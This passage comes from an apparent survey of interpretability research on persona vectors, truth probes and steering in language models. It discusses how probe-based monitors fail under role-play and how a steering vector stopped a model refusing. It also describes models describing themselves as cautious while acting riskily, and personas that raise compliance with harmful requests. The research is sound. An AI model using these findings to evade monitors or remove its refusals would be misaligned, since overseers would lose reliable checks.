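After the simpler fine-tuning, Llama identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but falsehoods that the character would have believed scored only slightly higher than before. Under pressure, Llama often withdrew these false claims while staying in character. In an example from *When Role Playing, Do Models Believe What They Say*, a LessWrong post on the study, the model backs down in character by saying that the whole question of the aether is beyond its competence.

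The table makes emergent misalignment look somewhat broader than it was. Its truth score covers only the two kinds of falsehood whose scores rose most, denials of historical atrocities and endorsements of the people responsible, while its behavioural results cover 13 kinds of statement. Scores for neutral falsehoods hardly changed. But Sturgeon and colleagues found a similar rise for atrocity statements after training another model on insecure code, so the rise isn't specific to one training set.

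Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction itself. The researchers trained a new truth probe on each fine-tuned Llama and compared it with the original probe. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.58 after misalignment training and averaged 0.40 after Open Character Training. It averaged 0.82 across the 15 characters after the simpler fine-tuning, and another comparison in the paper gives 0.97. An old probe can still detect a change after the direction rotates. In the misaligned models, the original probe showed a rise at least as large as the new ones did.

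These results seem to conflict with the reversals in Gemma, but the role-plays were very different. A system prompt that tells a model to be Darwin makes the pretence explicit. In the chakra conversation, the model had made false claims about the topic in its earlier turns. The probes also differed, since Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on plain statements and Lampinen and colleagues trained theirs on answers in an assistant's turn. The position of the statements in the conversation probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Sturgeon and colleagues mostly put them in the user's turn but found similar results when they put them in the assistant's. Applying both probes to both sets of role-plays would show how much of the disagreement comes from the probes.

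### Traits and preferences under other personas

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, extracts persona vectors for the same traits while a model plays different characters. It reports that a trait such as assertiveness has a materially different vector under each persona. These differences correspond to differences in steering effects and probe accuracy, which suggests that they aren't only stylistic. But two vectors can differ and still share a component that works under both personas, as the vectors from early and late pretraining may do.

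Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a direction that does keep working under several personas, at least in part. They gave models pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a piece of fiction, and recorded which task each model chose to do. From choices among 6,000 tasks they estimated a utility for each one, a number that is higher for tasks the model tends to prefer. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the activation x at the end of the task prompt:

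predicted utility = w · x + b

They call w the preference vector. On held-out tasks, the predictions correlated with the model's utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

The researchers trained the probe only on the default assistant. When they filled in the assistant's answers to harmful and harmless requests, the harmless ones scored 4.52 points higher on average in Gemma. When a prompt told Gemma to play a character who enjoys cruelty, the harmful ones scored 1.15 points higher. This reversal fits the direction's stated meaning, because the cruel character prefers harm, though the same kind of reversal would be a failure for a truth probe. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in Gemma, the gap narrowed without reversing.

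Gilg and colleagues trained a probe for each of seven personas, including the assistant, and applied each one to the other six. A good test of transfer has to rule out a probe that just repeats the assistant's preferences. The cruel character's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, so such a probe would score below zero when predicting them, but the assistant's probe scored 0.243. All 42 combinations beat the corresponding baseline.

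The transfer is only partial. A correlation of 0.243 explains only about 6% of the variance. When a probe was trained on one persona and tested on another, neither of them the assistant, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the preferences of the training persona, but only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing. An earlier abstract for *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* calls the representation "largely shared across personas", but the revised paper claims only that some preference information transfers.

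Steering gave stronger results in Gemma. The researchers added the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Across six personas, the chance of the model choosing the first task rose from about 5% at the most negative setting to about 95% at the most positive. The vector could make the cruel character choose a harmless task over a harmful one, so it doesn't simply strengthen obedience to the persona prompt. In open-ended conversation, however, it made the cruel character more cruel and had no measurable effect on how evil the assistant was. A direction can therefore consistently represent what the current character favours, while its effect on safety depends on the character.

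The researchers found no comparable steering effect in Qwen. The assistant's probe also failed on a version of Qwen that they had fine-tuned to be sadistic. Its predictions correlated with that model's preferences at −0.10. This might mean that fine-tuning creates separate preference representations while a prompt reuses existing ones. But in Llama 3.1 8B, a probe from the ordinary chat model did transfer to eleven versions fine-tuned to have different characters. The difference could come from model size or from the particular fine-tuning data.

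### Whether the probe ever measured truth

The direction that Lampinen and colleagues found may have kept the same meaning throughout. Their probe may have measured something like what the current character would assert, and looked like a truth probe because the default assistant usually asserts true things. The preference vector shows that a direction can track a property relative to the character. This interpretation also explains why the margin changed sides in the scripted argument, and it fits their own view that the model is playing a role.

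Some older evidence suggests that models tie truth to the speaker. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) describes small models trained on simple expressions answered by four artificial agents. Probes for truthfulness worked better on new operations when the training data had a truthful persona, that is, when the model could group agents by how truthful they were. A model trained on human text might likewise learn truth partly as what a reliable kind of speaker would say.

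The simplest version of the reply doesn't fit the opposite-day results, though. The second probe was trained to favour true answers on opposite day, when the model was about to assert false ones, and it still reversed in the chakra conversation. A better version is that the probe measured what the character believes. A character playing opposite day still has ordinary beliefs, but one who sincerely praises chakras does not. The table applies the possible meanings to an invented question, whether chakras can heal a broken leg.

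| Character | True answer | What the character believes | What the character says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | No | No | No |
| Assistant on opposite day | No | No | Yes |
| Sincere believer in chakras | No | Yes | Yes |
| Believer who hides the belief | No | Yes | No |

The second probe matches belief in the first three rows, although its training partly explains the match on opposite day. The last row would be a useful new test, because only a probe for the character's beliefs should favour "yes" there.

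The results for historical characters are harder to reconcile with the view that the truth direction tracks what a character believes. Darwin would have sincerely believed in the aether, yet playing such characters barely raised the truth scores of their false beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues also argue that the truth direction is separate from what a character would endorse, because it has a cosine of −0.003 with a direction that distinguishes believed from rejected falsehoods. That cosine is weak evidence, and the small effect of the role-play is a better argument, because two probes can point in very different directions and still pick up related information. Gilg and colleagues' probes for different personas had an average cosine of only 0.09, but a probe trained on one persona still predicted the preferences of others.

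The two truth probes most likely measured different properties. A probe trained on an assistant's answers can succeed by learning what the assistant accepts, while one trained on plain statements is less likely to depend on the speaker. If so, the reversals in Gemma are stronger evidence against the label "factuality" than against linear representation. They don't rule out a direction that tracks truth across roles, but to find one, researchers would need data in which the character's beliefs differ from the truth.

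### Monitors built on fixed directions

Relabelling the direction as a measure of the character's beliefs would not make a monitor that uses it to check for truth reliable. Users most need such a monitor when a chatbot has drawn them into a delusion, but a probe for the character's beliefs would not flag a falsehood that the character sincerely holds.

Checking the probe during a conversation is also hard. A developer could insert questions with known answers and confirm that the probe still scores them correctly, but some questions would have to cover the current topic, and someone would need to know those answers in advance. In the chakra conversation, the probe would have passed a check that used only general science questions, even while it was misclassifying the answers about chakras.

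Training on more varied roles should help. When Gilg and colleagues kept the number of training tasks at 2,000 but spread them over four personas instead of one, the average correlation on new personas rose from 0.49 to 0.71. The added examples have to resemble the situations where the monitor will be used, since adding opposite-day examples did not protect the factuality probe in long conversations. The training data may also need to include both sides of the dialogue, since *I and Thou: Turning the Mirror on the Machine*, a LessWrong post, reports that persona vectors for the same content differ substantially depending on whether the model or the user is speaking.

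Developers might also be able to correct for context instead of looking for a direction that context doesn't change. *Representational Geometry Reveals How Context Structures Concept Spaces in Language Models* finds that context moves different concepts by different amounts, but that the pattern is similar enough across six model families to predict some of the movement in one model from another. The paper studies ordinary concepts rather than persona traits, so it is an open question whether the same correction would work for sycophancy or deception.

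A simpler safeguard would be to monitor the model's position on the Assistant Axis. If the model moves outside its usual range, a developer could treat the other probes' readings as unreliable and send the conversation for a separate check. Nobody has yet shown that truth probes reverse mainly when a model is far along this axis. Researchers could test this by replaying the chakra and consciousness conversations and measuring the truth probes' readings and the model's position on the axis at every turn.

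## What successful steering and probing prove

Researchers usually support the claim that a model represents a trait as a direction by showing that a probe can read the trait along that direction, or that steering along it changes the model's behaviour. Both methods can succeed for other reasons. A probe may pick up information that the model never uses, and a steering vector may produce the trait through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

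### Why behaviour can't single out one vector

Suppose that everything after a certain layer depends on the activation h only through Wh, where W is a matrix with fewer rows than h has numbers. The output is then G(Wh) for some function G, and there are vectors n, other than zero, for which Wn = 0. Steering with v + n instead of v gives

G(W(h + α(v + n))) = G(Wh + αWv + αWn) = G(W(h + αv))

The outputs are identical for every prompt and steering strength, so no behavioural test can tell v from v + n.

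For example, let W = (2, 1), so that later layers use only the total 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the activation's two coordinates. Steering with v = (1, 0) raises this total by 2. Adding n = (−1, 2) to v gives (0, 2), which also raises the total by 2, because Wn = −2 + 2 = 0. The steering vectors v and v + n are at right angles and have the same effect.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves that, under an approximation, different steering vectors can have the same effect on a real network's output. It approximates the change in the model's output scores as αJv, where v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and J is the matrix of rates at which each score changes with each number in the activation. If Jn = 0, adding n to v does not change this approximation. The paper assumes that the network is smooth almost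 everywhere, that the prompts vary enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and that steering can affect the output.

These assumptions don't guarantee that such an n exists. A model has many more output scores than numbers in an activation, so every direction could have some effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite evidence that most directions have very little effect, but that makes vectors only nearly equivalent. J also changes with the prompt, so a vector that does nothing on one prompt may matter on another. Their definition of equivalence compares only outputs, but researchers who steer a model can also look at its activations. The proof supports the claim that, for mild steering, many candidate vectors can remain if researchers look only at behaviour.

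The experiments cover formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the trait scores very little, with an average Cohen's d (a difference in units of standard deviation) of 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But we would expect this even if each trait had exactly one direction, because the combined vector still contains all of the original. In Qwen, the random vectors also moved the scores for the next token 85% to 105% as far as the steering vector did.

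A second experiment compared two clearly different kinds of vector, a difference in means and the direction of greatest variation in the same activations. Their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores they produced differed by a d of less than 0.27. The pair with the lowest similarity, for sentiment in Llama, pointed in largely opposite directions, so they probably could not both strongly increase the trait. Their scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect on sentiment. Comparing each vector separately with no steering would show whether this was the case.

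### Perpendicular vectors with one effect

In 2024, alignment researchers searched for different vectors with the same effect. They started with a vector that made a small Qwen chat model answer in code when they added it at layer 8. They then trained new vectors to produce the same activations at layer 16, with each new vector at right angles to all the earlier ones. In the model's 2,048-dimensional activation space, they found roughly 800 vectors that made it write code, although the later ones were less reliable. Searches from three other starting vectors, including one that stopped the model refusing requests, also found many.

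The 800 vectors might all contain a little of one shared direction, so they don't show that the model represents code in 800 separate ways. The squared cosines between any one direction and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so with 800 vectors the typical cosine can be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. The new vectors were about 20 units long, so a typical one could push the activation at most about 0.7 units along a shared direction. The starting vector was 7 units long. If it pointed straight along that direction, the new vectors would have only a tenth of its push, which seems too little. If its cosine with the direction was only 0.1, its push would also be about 0.7 units.

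Two further results favour a shared direction. The new vectors stopped working when shortened to 7 units, and the average of several vectors still produced code once it was scaled back up. However, the later layers are non-linear, so they can turn perpendicular inputs into nearly identical outputs without any shared direction at layer 8. A better test would take the difference in means between code and ordinary prose, then search for vectors with that direction excluded. If it is the one main direction for code, the search should find far fewer vectors that work.

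*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) reports a similar pattern for traits that matter in AI agents. Yap extracted vectors for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference from a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The model then worked on 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. No two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086, yet all five, including the deference vector, made the model less likely to ask the user. Yap concludes that the vectors mainly affect a single tendency to act independently.

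Some of this agreement comes from the scoring, which counted a run as autonomous if the model never asked the user for help, even if it used no tools. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on this measure (d = 1.29), but they mostly suppressed activity and barely increased the use of other tools (d of about 0.25). The other three vectors clearly increased the use of other tools (d of 0.62 to 1.00), so a shared tendency is more plausible for them. Even so, 48% of the model's tool calls ran code under the autonomy vector, while 88% were web searches under the tool-use vector. The five vectors also came from four different layers, which makes most of the cosines hard to interpret. Yap reports no comparison with random vectors.

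A direction that a probe can read may not control behaviour. The vectors for risk calibration and tool use came from the same layer, and their probes were almost equally accurate, each explaining about 79% of the variance in its labels, but only the tool-use vector made the model more active. Yap concludes that the risk direction plays no part in causing behaviour. However, the probes learned to distinguish prompts written to bring out a trait from prompts written to suppress it, so the risk probe may have recognised the wording of the prompts rather than a tendency to take risks.

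Failed steering is also weak evidence. The autonomy vector had no clear effect when Yap added it only while the model was writing, but it worked when added while the model read the prompt. Zeng and colleagues found that steering can add little to a trait the model already shows strongly.

### Statements, choices and prompts

A direction can have a large effect and still represent something narrow. Kocielnik and colleagues built some directions from models' choices in a card game or a balloon game. In the same game, these directions changed the models' choices by a median of 42 times the standard deviation of random directions' effects, but they kept only 7% of their effect in the other game. They may therefore represent something like "turn over more cards" rather than a general willingness to take risks.

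These directions had little effect on what the models said about their attitude to risk, whereas the directions from descriptions of risk-taking people had changed only questionnaire answers. Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a direction B for behaviour with a direction S for self-reports:

v = (1 − β)B + sβS, scaled to a fixed length

Here β sets the balance between the two directions, and s is 1 or −1. Self-reports and choices moved together in 91% of cases when s = 1 and in opposite directions in 77% of cases when s = −1, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

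The study covers one trait in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and its games measure single decisions rather than long tasks. But a gap between what models say and what they do could affect other persona research, since much of it scores what a model writes in conversation. A model that says it would keep a stranger's wallet won't necessarily steal from a bank account it can access.

Steering toward a persona can also have different effects from describing the same persona in a prompt. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same personality profiles through steering and through prompts, then measured how often they complied with harmful requests. With prompts, the ranking of profiles from most to least risky was similar across models from three families (rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.96), but it didn't predict which profiles were riskiest under steering.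 Llama 3.1 8B was more vulnerable to steering, while Gemma 3 27B and two Qwen3.5 models were more vulnerable to prompts.

In Llama, a conscientious and agreeable profile was among the safest when set by a prompt but the least safe when set by steering. This reversal remained after the researchers matched how strongly the two methods brought out the persona on harmless questions. It seems to happen partly because the direction for conscientiousness points away from refusal. Conscientious people finish the tasks they are given, so a vector built from examples of them may also contain willingness to comply. The vector can make a model sound conscientious without reproducing all of the prompt's effects, so a safety test that uses only one method can miss a model's main weakness.

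### Features that need more than one dimension

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as needing several dimensions if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or into parts that never occur together. A feature for a place's location might split into latitude and longitude. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week don't split this way because they lie in order around a circle. A day at angle θ has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), which depend on each other, since the second must be 0 whenever the first is 1. No straight line can keep the days in order and also put Sunday next to Monday.

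A circle lies in a two-dimensional subspace, and Engels and colleagues consider circular features linear in that sense. Their discovery of such features refutes the idea that every concept has a single direction, but linear methods may still be able to find concepts represented as circles.

The circle causes trouble for steering because a straight path from Monday to Thursday cuts across the middle, where no day's activations lie. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted curves through Llama 3.1 8B's activations for weekdays, months, letters and ages. They then compared distances between activations with distances between the model's answer probabilities. The correlations were 0.89 to 0.999 for distances along the curve and 0.36 to 0.89 for straight-line distances. Steering along the curve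 moved the model through the days in order, while steering in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't adjacent.

A smooth curve can fit a set of points even if the model doesn't use the space between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this for the weekday circle, mainly in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. When they steered around the circle at an early layer, the model's output barely changed near each day and then switched quickly to the next. Moving an activation halfway from one day to the next changed the model's predicted time of day by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They attribute Wurgaft and colleagues' smooth steering results to the choice of layer 28 of 32, which is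 close to the output.

None of these three studies concerns personas or behavioural traits. Weekdays form a loop because the week repeats, and there is no similar reason to expect sycophancy to form one. But the studies do show that a straight line can miss structure that matters, and that a curve can suggest intermediate states the model doesn't have.

*Meandering on Manifolds*, by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, studies emotions, which are somewhat closer to personas. Goodfire recorded activations from Llama 3.1 8B at the end of each sentence in short stories and fitted a curved surface to them. As the mood of a story changed, the activations moved along paths on this surface. But these are emotions the model recognises in a text, not its own traits. Goodfire also didn't compare steering along the surface with steering in a straight line, so the result provides little evidence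 on whether curved paths would control a persona better.

### Curved steering for behavioural traits

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for behavioural traits in *Curveball Steering*. Their method adds features to each activation, such as products (h₁h₂) and squares (h₁²). It takes a straight step in this larger space, then finds an activation that roughly matches the result. In the original space, repeated steps follow a curve. The table gives each trait's increase over no steering, in percentage points for multiple-choice questions and in points on a judge's 100-point scale for open-ended answers.

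| Trait | Llama 3.2 1B: straight | Llama 3.2 1B: curved | Phi-3.5-mini: straight | Phi-3.5-mini: curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness (multiple choice) | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Wealth-seeking (multiple choice) | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Power-seeking (multiple choice) | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Accepting correction (multiple choice) | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humour (open-ended) | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
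| Rudeness (open-ended) | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement (open-ended) | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness (open-ended) | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

Curved steering did better than straight steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. It had no consistent advantage in open-ended answers, where it did better in three comparisons, worse in four, and tied in one. The open-ended results matter more for control, because the multiple-choice questions resemble the questionnaires that Kocielnik and colleagues found to be poor guides to behaviour.

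The benefit on multiple-choice questions may not come from curvature itself. Raval and colleagues found that different clusters of activations had different best steering directions. Their method automatically changes direction between clusters, but a separate straight vector for each cluster might work as well. That would fit the view that persona directions are local at least as well as the view that traits are curved.

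Their direct measurement of curvature is also weak evidence. They divide the distance along a fitted surface by the straight-line distance and treat ratios well above 1 as a sign that the space is curved. But they measure the straight-line distance in the compressed coordinates of the network that fits the surface, while the distance along the surface depends on how that network maps those coordinates back to activations. If the mapping tripled every length, the ratio would be 3 even on a flat surface.

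### What the usual controls rule out

Defenders of linear directions can reply that the best studies include more evidence than steering. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' persona vectors outperformed random and shuffled controls and still worked on new kinds of prompts. Ablating a misalignment direction nearly eliminated misaligned answers, and Kim and colleagues found that a non-linear probe gave almost no improvement over a linear one. A meaningless vector would probably fail tests like these.

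This is good evidence against the suggestion that steering merely disturbs a model. It doesn't fully solve the identification problem, because a vector that differs from v only by n has the same effect as v on every prompt and beats random vectors by the same margin. Ablation is more informative. In the earlier example, where W = (2, 1), suppose the activation is (3, 1) when the model shows the trait and (1, 1) when it doesn't. The table shows the total that later layers use after ablating each of three directions. All three raise that total by 2 when used as steering vectors.

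| Direction removed | Total with the trait | Total without the trait | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablation rules out (0, 2), because removing that direction leaves the trait's effect intact, but it doesn't show which of the other two is the trait's direction. The model's activations differ along (1, 0), so a difference in means would find that vector. Later layers respond most strongly along (0.8, 0.4), so a search for the shortest effective steering vector would find that one instead. Either could reasonably be called the trait's direction, and two studies could report different vectors just because they used different methods, even if both were done well.

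Looking at the edited activations can help distinguish the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4). To turn the trait off, a researcher could edit (3, 1) so that it has the same projection as (1, 1). Editing along (1, 0) produces (1, 1), an activation that the model reaches on its own. Editing along (0.8, 0.4) produces (1.4, 0.2), which has the right projection but matches neither natural activation. An edit that works only by creating unnatural activations may show how the model can be controlled without showing how it normally represents the trait.

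### Tests for a claim of linear representation

The evidence a direction needs depends on its use. A developer who wants to make a model less sycophantic can use any vector that reliably does so without harming other behaviour. Concluding from a low reading that a model isn't malicious requires much more evidence, because the model could represent malice along a direction that the monitor doesn't measure. The table lists tests for each kind of claim and the alternative explanation each test addresses.

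| Claim | Test | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The trait is readable | Predict the trait on new topics, including when no prompt asked for it | The probe recognises the topic or the instruction |
| The trait is readable | Repeat the test in long conversations and under other personas | The direction tracks something that usually accompanies the trait |
| The direction controls the trait | Compare it with random vectors of the same length and vectors from shuffled labels | Any large push has a similar effect |
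| The direction controls the trait | Remove cues such as answer length, format and quantity words from the vector, then steer again | The vector works through those cues |
| The direction controls the trait | Steer in both directions on new tasks, and measure actions as well as statements | The effect is limited to one questionnaire or game, or the trait has no room to rise |
| The model normally uses the direction | Ablate it, and compare the result with ablating a random direction | Steering produces the trait by an unusual route |
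| The model normally uses the direction | Set the projection to values that occur naturally, and check that the edited activations look natural too | The effect depends on activations that the model never produces |
| One straight direction is enough | Compare it with non-linear probes and curved steering, at equal coherence | The trait has curved structure or several local directions |
| It is the only direction | Search for others that still work after removing their overlap with it | Several directions can control the trait |
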